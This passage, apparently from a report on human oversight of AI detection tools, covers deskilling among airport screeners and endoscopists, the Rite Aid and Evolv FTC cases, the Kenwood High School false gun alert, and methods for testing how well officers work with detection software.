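With image on alarm only, image training could become the main way officers practise, where it used to supplement the job. An X-Ray Tutor session shows 150 to 300 images in 20 minutes. At that pace, the European minimum of 12 hours a year amounts to 5,400 to 10,800 images, more than the officer would see at work.

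### What happened to endoscopists

The best-known measurement of skill after the introduction of AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting polyps (growths in the bowel). Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

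They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop point to "a genuine change in behavior".

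The study compares two periods, and other things besides the use of AI changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment didn't capture, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

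*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist unconnected with the subway simulation, adds that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Without them, it is hard to tell whether doctors had lost skill or were just hurrying.

In the later period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had achieved without it, even though a review of 20 randomised trials found that such software raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of those trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working alone. A change in the patients would also explain why the later rates were low both with and without the software. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation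 is right.

Later evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation among other possible causes of that study's result. A Norwegian team studied the question prospectively in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measuring the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research inconsistent and cites a prospective trial, apparently this one, that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

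Even a firm result would be hard to apply to airports. A doctor steers a camera and must bring a growth into view, while an officer receives an image of the whole bag. Doctors also find adenomas in about a quarter of patients, so they get far more practice with real findings than officers do. Having less practice could make officers more vulnerable to skill loss, or they may already depend so heavily on training that the software makes little difference.

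### Will the skill matter less as software improves?

Someone could accept that officers will lose skill but question whether an airport should pay to prevent it. Pilots no longer navigate by the stars, and better software leaves fewer items for officers to find.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose, using invented rates, that officers find 80% of the items the software misses if they practice and 60% if they don't, and that every correct alarm leads to a search that finds the item.

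| Software's hit rate | Items found with the officer at 80% | Items found with the officer at 60% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

The real loss may be even smaller, because the items that good software misses are probably hard for people to find too. If the software has a 99% hit rate, an airport might well save more lives by spending its training budget on teaching officers to search bags by hand.

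But the table assumes the software is running. If it were off 2% of the time, the same decline in skill would lower the overall detection rate by 0.4 points, twice the loss from the machine's misses. An airport could close the affected lanes or search more bags by hand, but if a fault affected every lane on a busy morning, few officers would be free for hand searches. The table also leaves out items the software isn't designed to detect. Its hit rate for those is zero, so the detection rate for them falls by the full 20 points, however well the software detects everything else.

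Where officers may dismiss alarms, an officer who can't recognise the item in a marked area can dismiss a correct detection, however good the software is. The counter-view is therefore strongest for searching unmarked images and weakest for recognising items. An airport that has to reduce training should cut search practice before practice in recognising prohibited items and everyday objects.

### Ways to keep the skill

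The obvious remedy is to have officers sometimes work without the aid. At a lane where officers still view every image, the airport could delay the software's frame until the officer has clicked "OK" or "NOT OK", then let her revise her answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues mention it as something to study. The officer has to search every image herself and still gets the software's help, but this takes longer, and she might rush her first answer if she knows she can change it.

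With image on alarm only, an airport could also send officers a random 5% of the unmarked bags. In the example of 10,000 bags, this would add 475 images and nearly double the number they see. Officers would see some ordinary bags again, but on average only one in 950 of the added images would contain an item, so they would still need a simulator to practise finding items.

Officers can rotate between lanes with and without software only while an airport has both. When screening by image on alarm only leaves few images to view, managers have to choose whether to share them among all officers or give them to a few specialists. Sharing keeps everyone familiar with the task but may give nobody enough practice. Specialists keep their skill, but there are too few of them to staff every lane if the software fails.

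The Polish study is a reason not to rely on either kind of break from the software. The doctors there performed 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. If AI caused the drop, working without it almost half the time didn't prevent it. People who regularly work without the aid may also need feedback on what they miss.

Simulators provide that feedback, and they have the best evidence of the three remedies, although that evidence is about building skill rather than keeping it. An airport that introduces image on alarm only should at least keep up the 20 minutes of simulator training a week that worked at the two European airports, and show many of the images without frames. It could also train officers in how to search an image. *Enhancing Human Performance at the Airport Security Checkpoint* (Kudrick and Speed, 2015) describes a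 TSA trial of a program that tracks officers' eyes and gives them feedback as they search. The trial involved 115 officers over five days, and included four and a half hours of training, but the presentation gives no results.

To find out how many simulator hours are enough, an airport could give different amounts to different groups of officers who work at lanes with image on alarm only, and test everyone without the aid every few months. The tests should start before the software arrives. Without a record of how well officers searched before, the airport would struggle, as the Polish researchers did, to tell lost skill from other changes.

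## Guards at schools, shops and venues

Airport officers who are out of practice can go back to a simulator, and European law sets aside hours for this training. The people who respond to an alert at a school or shop may have had only an hour or two of training, or no recorded training. Their alerts are also more often about a person than a bag. A false alarm at an airport usually delays a passenger for a few minutes while they are searched, but in a shop it can lead to a public accusation, and at a school it can bring armed police.

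When a system flags a gun, someone should look at the image before anyone calls the police. People can often tell a gun from a snack in a clear picture, and a needless armed police response does far more harm than a needless bag search. The case for sending every explosives alarm to a further search therefore doesn't apply to gun alarms.

### What a guard's licence covers

In the United Kingdom, the Security Industry Authority licenses guards under a 2001 law and requires them to earn a recognised qualification first. Guards supplied under contract by a security company need a licence, but those employed directly by a shop or school generally don't. Door staff at pubs and clubs need one either way.

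American states set their own training rules for guards. New York requires 8 hours of training before a guard starts work, 16 more on the job within 90 days, and 8 each year after that. California requires 8 hours before the first assignment, 32 more within six months, and 8 each year after that. California's initial 40 hours are less than half the 100 that federal law requires for a new airport officer.

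None of these laws mentioned AI tools when first passed. Regulators can add such tools to a syllabus without new legislation, but a licence alone is no evidence that a guard has ever seen a false alert. Licensing also doesn't cover everyone who acts on a false alert. In the Baltimore County case below, a school principal set the police response in motion.

### Rite Aid and the false matches

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared customers' faces on camera with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, so the allegations never went to trial.

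According to the FTC's complaint (2023), company policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that employees had received it. The materials often covered little more than how to use the website and app and add people to the database. They mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. Rite Aid trained security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible", but never taught anyone the limits of the technology, how to tell whether a camera image was good enough to use, or how to compare two faces.

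The whole procedure relied on employees' ability to compare faces. An alert generally showed the stored photograph, the new camera image and an instruction. Employees were to follow the instruction if they thought both images showed the same person. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

Employees had little else to help them judge a match. The software gave each match a confidence score, but the alerts generally left it out. Low-scoring matches were more likely to be false, so the score would have been a useful warning. Employees needed it most in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, because low-scoring matches were significantly more common there.

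As Rite Aid's one check, employees were supposed to call out the name in the database before asking anyone to leave. But by July 2020 most entries had no full name, and employees recorded thousands of cases in which they had asked someone to leave based on an entry with no name.

Employees also went beyond the instructions in the alerts. When the instruction was only to observe customers or provide customer service, employees recorded asking customers to leave more often than they recorded observing them. In one store, they called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave, although employees described the stored photograph as showing a white woman with blonde hair. In another case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

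A lack of skill in comparing faces is unlikely to explain the woman's case, since anyone who looked at both pictures would have seen the difference. The employees may not have looked until afterwards, which would be a plainer example of automation bias or complacency than any of the X-ray experiments produced. An hour of training on the finer points of facial comparison wouldn't have prevented it, but requiring employees to name two matching features before approaching anyone might have.

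Some false matches could be identified without examining the face. Over five days, one photograph produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, more than one person could have visited in that time. Over about seven months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person. If the alerts had stated where and when the chain had taken the photograph, employees would have had good reason to doubt many of them, though not proof, because people do travel.

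#### What the missing records would have shown

Rite Aid's later software let employees mark an alert as a "bad match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. The FTC noted when it announced the case that the company didn't make sure that they did. Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

Too many alerts have no recorded outcome to work out how often the software was wrong. For example, if there are 300 alerts, employees might record an outcome for 100 and mark 60 of those as bad matches. The share of false alerts would be 20% if all the unrecorded alerts were correct, and 87% if they were all false. The 60% in the records could therefore be too high or too low. An employee who has just thrown out the wrong customer also has a motive not to record the outcome.

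Even an incomplete record of outcomes can identify a bad photograph. One photograph that a store in the Bronx added in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every outcome they recorded was a bad match. If half of the alerts had been correct, the chance of even 20 bad matches in a row would have been about one in a million. Reviewing these entries would have been enough to show that the photograph should be deleted.

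#### What the order demanded

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If the company adopted a similar system later, it would have to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators, and stop using it if it could not control the harm. These requirements are more specific about operators than anything in the guard licensing laws, but they apply only to Rite Aid. The company closed its last stores in 2025, so the required training will never be tested in practice.

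Other retailers can still learn from the complaint what the regulator expects. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists the failure to train and oversee employees as a separate allegation from the failures to test the software and control image quality. A shop that bought more accurate software but left its staff untrained would address only part of the complaint.

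### Evolv and what customers believed

In November 2024, the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and public transit systems. The case concerned marketing rather than guard training. The FTC alleged that the company had made false claims about how well its AI could detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items.

Evolv had insisted that its scanner was a weapons detector, not a metal detector. In its complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal, and harmless metal objects can set it off.

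A vendor's claims can easily become a school guard's training, and this affects how the guard responds to alerts. A guard who has heard that the machine detects only weapons will treat an alert almost as an accusation, while one who knows that it reacts to metal will expect to find a laptop or a binder. Both will open the bag, but the first is more likely to frighten the student, and perhaps to call for help before looking.

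The same claim can mislead her about people who set off no alert. A guard who believes the scanner finds every weapon has no reason to watch anyone it lets through. She needs a source other than the sales brochure to learn what the product can't detect.

Evolv settled with the FTC but denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI and requires it to let certain school customers cancel their contracts. Neither term provides for retraining guards, and schools that kept their scanners still had to review what they had told staff about them.

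KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reported that some Utah schools had trouble with the detectors while others valued them as a deterrent. If students believe a scanner works, it may well deter them from bringing weapons, whatever its hit rate. The guard beside it, however, shouldn't assume that it works.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which searches the school district's camera footage for guns, raised an alert. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the students, searched them and found no weapon.

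| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert reaches school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three safety officials review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Dispatchers send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Most of these times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026).

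The human check worked, then, and it took no more than two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes after it had cleared the student.

#### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Under the district's protocol, trained staff in its central safety office decide whether an alert is real. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody does anything further. Principals and other administrators receive the same alerts only to keep them informed.

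Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. That November, The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the text announcing a cancellation. The principal told them she noticed that text only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

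The students' lawyer gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. He says that the principal overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority. A court may have to decide which account is right. If she missed the message, staff need to check an alert's current status routinely before they phone anyone, and the screen needs to display that status prominently. If she saw the message and disagreed, staff need to know who may reopen a cancelled alert and how.

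The principal's report also separated the alert from its cancellation. According to the complaint, the system automatically sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the original alert. But the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police. That message didn't include the cancellation, so a dispatcher could easily have taken it for new information from someone at the scene. By the time the first officer arrived, the description had changed from an object in a video frame to "a suspicious person with a weapon".

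Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert worked for the police department, so the police had the alert and, if the complaint is right, its cancellation. A lawyer for the students told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that all the officers also had photographs of a boy holding a bag of chips. If so, the officers had a chance to correct the mistake, and training only principals wouldn't be enough.

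#### Two meanings of "verified"

Omnilert's staff reviewed the image before any school official saw it. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that the company said its staff "verified" the image and forwarded it within seconds. Omnilert sends on anything that could be a firearm, and the district's staff then decide whether it is enough of a threat to involve the police.

Both standards are reasonable for their stage, but a principal who hears that an alert is "verified" could easily assume that somebody has seen a gun. Staff should use separate words for the two decisions, and "possible gun, under review" is clearer than "verified".

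Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. According to the lawsuit, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. Such a score usually measures how closely an image resembles what the software has learned to look for, and takes little account of how rarely people carry guns outside this school. It is easy to misread 90% as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun, but according to the Inspector General, fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required anyone to notify law enforcement. Rite Aid's employees would have benefited from seeing their system's scores, but they would also have needed to know what they meant.

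The students' lawyer says that the county gets 12 false alerts a day. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, but it is consistent with the thousands of alerts since 2023 that the Inspector General found. Across the 9,500 cameras in the Inspector General's report, that is about one false alert per camera every two years. A vendor could honestly call that rare, even though the people who review alerts for the whole district see a dozen a day.

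#### What staff had learned, and what followed

Officials told the investigators that administrators and principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators couldn't confirm this because the district couldn't produce attendance logs. They found only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training. As with Rite Aid, the lack of records makes it impossible to tell whether the training failed or never took place.

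The district retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and now reminds staff of the protocol during annual safety training. Administrators worried about an alert are to contact the head of school safety or the head of schools directly. The Inspector General also recommended training executive staff and the police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same display.

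Changing the display may help more than the extra training, because a principal who remembers the protocol can still miss a message hidden on her phone screen.

The Inspector General found no bias in the software, which analyzes objects and movement, not a person's race. Allen's family disagrees. The finding addresses only part of their complaint, because they also ask whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that doesn't use race can still have different error rates across races. The district could check by comparing those rates, if it recorded who set off each false alert.

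The four students sued the district, the county, its police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. They want the court to bar use of the system until the district improves its training and protocols, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. If they succeed, operator training would become a condition of using the tool in at least one county.

### Handling the alert and the person

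Checking an alert before sending police takes time, and a gunman can do terrible harm in two minutes. The danger is real, as a deadly shooting at a Nashville school showed in January 2025, when Omnilert's software did not detect a hidden gun beforehand. But if police went out to every alert in Baltimore County, more than 99 trips in 100 would be needless. Each would carry some risk to whoever was in front of the camera, and officers would probably soon stop hurrying. A school can use the two minutes for steps that do little harm if the alert is false, such as sending someone to lock the nearest doors.

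The person checking an alert should name the object before cancelling it, as an officer should before dismissing a knife alarm. If she can't, she should look for another camera angle or earlier footage. Practice images should include ordinary things people hold, such as phones and snacks. Trainers should also vary the hand's position and angle, the lighting and the image quality, because the Inspector General concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, while Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

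Whoever cancels an alert has to make sure that everyone who might act on it knows it has been cancelled, including people who heard about it by phone. Because messages can go unread, the reviewer should ask for a reply from anyone who could call the police. Anyone who does call them should first check the alert's current status and then explain where the information came from, for example by saying, "The software flagged a possible gun at 7:04, and I haven't seen one myself."

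Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This rule goes a little too far, because reviewers can also be wrong. Someone who sees a gun in person should call the police whatever the system shows, but someone who has only looked at the same picture again should take any doubts to the reviewers, because she has no new information.

How a guard treats a flagged person matters most where alerts are least reliable. Most alerts are false wherever threats are rare, so she should start by assuming the person has done nothing wrong. At a scanner she can say, "Something in your bag set it off. May I have a look?" In a shop she can keep her distance and offer help while a colleague compares the photographs. She should never voice an accusation she hasn't checked. Rite Aid forbade its employees to reveal that it used facial recognition, so they could not honestly explain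 a mistake.

A guard who has good reason to believe that someone is armed shouldn't approach to make conversation, and police officers have to protect themselves too. But officers who know that an alert is unconfirmed can look at the photograph on the way and decide how to approach.

A record of each alert needs only the time, the camera or scanner, what the object or person turned out to be, who cancelled the alert, and what anyone did to the person. The last is easy to leave out, but an employer that counts false alerts and not the searches and expulsions that follow won't notice when staff exceed their instructions, as Rite Aid's did.

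Schools could rehearse the Kenwood sequence with a drill, invented here and untested, in which the safety office sends a practice alert to a principal's phone and cancels it 90 seconds later, while she is watching the video. The office then checks whether she still calls the police officer. Some practice alerts should show a real gun and stay open, or staff would learn that every alert gets cancelled. The police dispatcher has to take part and know that it is a drill. Schools should measure how long the cancellation takes to reach the last person who could send officers.

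Maryland may yet add something like this to its rules. Under a 2025 law, the state is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection in public middle and high schools. The study covers ways to detect weapons and report them rapidly to law enforcement, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). After Kenwood, it would make sense for the study to also examine how rapidly a school can retract a report.

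Buyers can set requirements in their contracts without waiting for a law. Baltimore County's three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends in 2027. A new one could require training with attendance records, regular figures on false alerts, and acknowledgment from recipients when an alert is cancelled. Without such terms, a buyer may get a contract like Rite Aid's first, in which the vendor promised nothing about accuracy and disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. That left the job of catching errors to employees who had one or two hours of training.

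## Testing whether an officer can work with the machine

Employers need a test to find out whether an officer can work with the software, because an attendance log only records who took a course. The test can measure unaided detection (how well the officer finds prohibited items with the software switched off), joint performance (how well the officer and the software do together), and response to machine errors (what the officer does when the software misses an item, frames the wrong object or raises a false alarm). An officer can do well on the first two and still handle the software's errors badly.

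### Two officers with the same score

Suppose two officers each find 80% of prohibited items in a test without software. They then use software to judge 1,000 images, 100 of which contain an item. The software has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These numbers are invented.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms accepted | 82 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Items found that the software missed | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
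| False alarms accepted | 9 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Harmless bags without an alarm rejected | 36 of 855 | 0 of 855 |
| All items found | 90% | 90% |
| All harmless bags rejected | 5% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |

Officer B has copied the software. She could have earned her score by looking only for the software's frames, although her unaided result suggests that she could have found most of the ten items the software missed. Officer A found eight of those ten but dismissed eight correct alarms. The two need different training, but an examiner who saw only the totals would give them the same mark. Calculating d′ wouldn't distinguish them, because it uses the same two totals.

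Overall accuracy barely reflects the difference because the machine misses items in so few of the images. If Officer B had found eight of the ten items the machine missed, her accuracy would have risen by only 0.8 percentage points. At a checkpoint where the software misses an item in one image in 1,000, an officer could overlook every one of those items and her accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

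### Four scores that separate them

An examiner can tell the two officers apart by scoring each kind of machine output separately.

| Score | Calculation | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on machine misses | Items found, out of all items that the software should have marked but left without a frame | 80% | 0% |
| Hit rate when a miscue is present | Items found, out of all items in images where the frame marks a harmless area instead | not tested | not tested |
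| Share of true alarms dismissed | Correct alarms dismissed, out of all correct alarms | 9% | 0% |
| Share of false alarms accepted | False alarms accepted, out of all alarms on harmless bags | 20% | 100% |

Officer B rejects every bag with a frame, so she would reject every bag with a miscue and appear to have found every knife. To prevent this, Huegli and colleagues' 2025 experiment required officers to click on the suspicious object before rejecting a bag, and counted a hit only if the officer had marked the real threat. The researchers also calculated compliance separately for correct and incorrect alarms.

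A low hit rate on items the software misses doesn't by itself prove that an officer relies on it too much. The examiner also needs to know how well the officer does without the software on the same images or equally difficult ones. An officer who finds 50% of these items unaided and 45% with the software mainly needs training in reading images, while one who drops from 80% to zero has stopped searching the images.

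The examiner should apply the last score only where officers may dismiss alarms, since elsewhere they have to accept them all.

### How threat image projection works

Airports already test officers at work with threat image projection (TIP). An American patent, *Threat image projection system*, sets out the procedure:

1. A manager sets how often simulated items appear and in what mix of categories. The frequency depends on the number of bags that pass through, with some randomness, and not on the time.
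2. When a projection is due, the computer picks an item from its library and checks that it fits inside the passenger's bag. If it doesn't, the computer cancels the projection and tells the officer, who may have glimpsed it.
3. If the item fits, the computer superimposes it on the image of the bag.
4. The officer has a limited time, such as 6 seconds, to press a "threat" button.
5. A message tells her whether she found or missed the item, and the computer stores the result under her name.

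In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers over four years at a European airport. When an officer found a projected item, she inspected the bag again without it. If she pressed the button when the computer had projected nothing, the bag was sent for a search.

Some systems show a stored image of an entire bag instead of adding an item to the image of a real one. The European Commission's rules allow this only if the officer can't see the real bags entering the machine, since she would otherwise notice an image with no matching bag. Some stored bags can be harmless, which lets the test measure false alarms as well as hits and misses. Adding items to real bags doesn't give a usable false alarm rate. Officers at the European airport rejected many real bags for good reasons,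 such as liquids over the limit, and the system counted those rejections together with the officers' mistakes.

CT makes threat image projection harder because an officer can rotate the image, so a simulated item has to look right from every side and can't pass through the objects around it. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, call the move to three dimensions a significant challenge.

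TIP generally puts simulated prohibited items into 1–4% of bags, and the systems at the European airport put them into 2.9%. TIP and covert tests, in which someone carries a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, together raise prevalence to about 2–4%. Nearly all of this increase comes from TIP, since the airport projected about 1,000 simulated items for every covert test that Buser and colleagues analysed.

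### Does the software mark projected items?

In the patent, the computer adds the item to the picture on the officer's monitor. If detection software had already analysed the scan, it would not frame the added item. Every projection would then look like a miss by the software, and TIP would never show whether officers dismiss correct alarms.

The published European rules don't settle whether projected items should trigger an alarm, and there appears to be no public account of how today's EDSCB and APIDS treat these items. Buser's data can't be used to answer the question, because the scanners at that airport had no automated explosives detection. The manufacturer Rapiscan Systems offers both automated alarms and three-dimensional TIP on its 920CT scanner, so the question already matters to buyers.

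Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, planned a trial for the US Federal Aviation Administration with an early CT scanner for checked bags. The manufacturer was to insert stored images of whole bags together with their alarms, and supervisors were to control the numbers of true and false alarms. They planned to measure hit and false alarm rates separately for the machine, for the officer's decisions on its alarms, and for the two together.

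This trial was close to what an airport needs today, but it had a large gap: it could not have tested how officers respond to machine misses, because they saw only bags that had triggered an alarm, as they would with image on alarm only. Its standard for officers was also very low. For each type of alarm, they had to accept true alarms more often than false ones, so an officer who accepted 51% of the true alarms and 50% of the false ones would have met the standard.

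At a lane where officers view every image, TIP could test how well officers work with the software if the system framed projected items about as often as the software detects real ones and left the rest unmarked. It could also test miscues. If the software raises false alarms on 5% of bags and the computer chooses bags at random, about 5% of projected items will land in a bag that already has a frame around something harmless. The average officer at the European airport saw 345 projections in six months, and at that rate about 17 would be miscues. The airport would only have to record the frame along with the officer's answer, provided the system doesn't avoid bags that have triggered an alarm.

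Before relying on TIP scores at a lane with detection software, an airport should therefore ask the manufacturer whether the software draws frames around projected items, how often it does so, and whether the log records them.

### What the other tests can measure

| Method | Unaided detection | Joint performance | Response to machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised image interpretation test | Yes, if the images have no frames | Only if they have frames | Only if some frames are wrong or missing |
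| TIP | Yes, at a lane without software | Depends on whether projected items receive frames | Depends on whether projected items receive frames |
| Covert tests | Only at a lane without software | Yes, for the whole checkpoint | Yes, but with too few tests to judge one officer |
| Supervisors' observation | Hardly | Partly | Whether the officer follows procedure, but seldom whether she is right |

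The EU's standardised image interpretation test, which officers must pass to obtain and keep certification, is well suited to measuring unaided detection. An authority could add images with frames, since the rules don't forbid it, but it would have to decide whose software to imitate. The European Commission requires each country to standardise certification, but the software differs between lanes and changes with updates. A national test could include a general set of machine errors to check whether officers finish their search and judge frames sensibly, but not whether they know the weaknesses of the software at their own lane.

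Covert tests are the only method here in which the real software responds to a real item. At the European airport, the quality control team chose the items and their hiding places, and recruited people to carry them through. The team recorded the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty. They discussed the result with the officers, then reviewed the X-ray image and rated the difficulty again. At a lane with detection software, the team could also record whether the software raised an alarm, and on what. Without that information, the records look the same whether the officer found a bomb herself or overlooked it and the software caught it.

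Covert tests are too rare to judge how an individual officer responds to machine misses. Buser and colleagues had an average of 2.5 tests per officer over four years. If the software missed one test item in ten, an officer would need about 200 tests to meet 20 machine misses, which would take some 300 years at that rate. Across the whole airport, the 1,184 tests would have included about 118 machine misses, enough for a useful estimate of how often its officers catch them.

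Covert tests also provide a check on TIP. Officers passed 79% of them on average. Officers whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores therefore help predict how well officers detect real items. But officers found more of the projected items than of the real ones, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that an officer will catch 90% of weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn against replacing covert tests with TIP, partly because officers who meet threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once they see the message that the computer projected nothing.

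A supervisor who watches an officer can see whether she sends explosives alarms to the search table and keeps looking after judging a frame. Both habits are worth checking, but the supervisor usually can't tell whether the officer was right to dismiss an alarm, and will rarely see the machine miss an item. In 20 minutes at 200 bags an hour, an officer judges about 67 images. If one image in 1,000 contains an item the software missed, the chance that at least one appears in that time is about 6%, and the supervisor may overlook it too.

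Cormier and Fobes pointed out that supervisors sometimes help officers resolve alarms, so results from live work don't always reflect the officer's performance alone. They planned separate tests away from the checkpoint for this reason. Under the EU's certification rules, the authority or someone acting for it must carry out every part of the assessment except the evaluation of performance at work, so an employer may evaluate its own staff on that part.

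### What 16 out of 20 proves

Suppose a test includes 20 machine misses and an officer finds 16 of the items. Her score is 80%, but with other images she might have found 14 or 18. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for her true hit rate, where p is her score as a proportion, n is the number of machine misses and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If an officer catches 16 of 20 threats the machine missed, the 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so she could be mediocre or excellent. If she catches 64 of 80, the interval narrows to 70–87%. An examiner who wanted to know her hit rate to within 5 points either way would need to test her on about 250 machine misses.

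This is a serious problem for certification. If the pass mark were 16 out of 20, an officer with a true hit rate of 80% would fail 37% of the time, while one with a true hit rate of 70% would pass 24% of the time. It would be hard to defend dismissing an officer over such a result.

A short test can still identify an extreme case. An officer who finds none of the 20 items almost certainly has a true hit rate below about 16%, and if she does well without the software, she is an Officer B. Examiners could reasonably use a short test to decide who needs more practice or a longer test, and base certification on more evidence.

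TIP could supply some of that evidence, though less than its volume suggests. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of officers' TIP scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers rather than chance. They took 0.7 as the minimum for a first indication and 0.8 as the minimum where a score has consequences for the individual. On average, scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after 125 projections per officer, 0.8 after 214 and 0.9 after 481.

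The number of projections needed rose as officers improved. In the last six months of the study, it took 189 to reach 0.7, about twice as many as at the start, and 82% of officers had seen too few to reach 0.8. Buser and colleagues suggest the likely cause is that almost all officers were finding almost all the threats, so the test couldn't separate good officers from very good ones. They advise replacing the easiest images as the average hit rate nears 90%. The same effect may explain why Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, found TIP scores reliable for hold baggage but not for cabin baggage, where hit rates were high.

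These figures are for all projected items together. If a TIP system left one item in ten without a frame, the average officer would meet about 35 simulated machine misses in six months. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted Buser's data well, predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Going from 125 items to 35 (k = 0.28) lowers a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.4, so more than half of the variation between officers' scores on machine misses would be chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about three years. These estimates assume that officers differ about as much in finding unmarked items as they do in TIP generally. If software makes some officers stop searching while others carry on, they differ more, and fewer items would be enough.

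A test too short to certify an individual officer may still be long enough to evaluate a training programme, because chance errors largely cancel out across many officers. Suppose each officer sees 20 threats that the machine missed, and officers' true hit rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Comparing two groups of 100 officers would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points in average hit rate. With 20 officers in each group, the course would have to raise the hit rate by about 12 points for the same chance.

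### A trial that would show whether a course works

Cormier and Fobes came closest to a suitable design. Newly trained officers were to take a test away from the checkpoint, work for 8 hours without TIP and two weeks with it, and then take a second test. The researchers would follow them at work for another two months. But every group was to go through the same sequence. The officers were new to a complicated machine, so they would probably have improved over two weeks with or without TIP.

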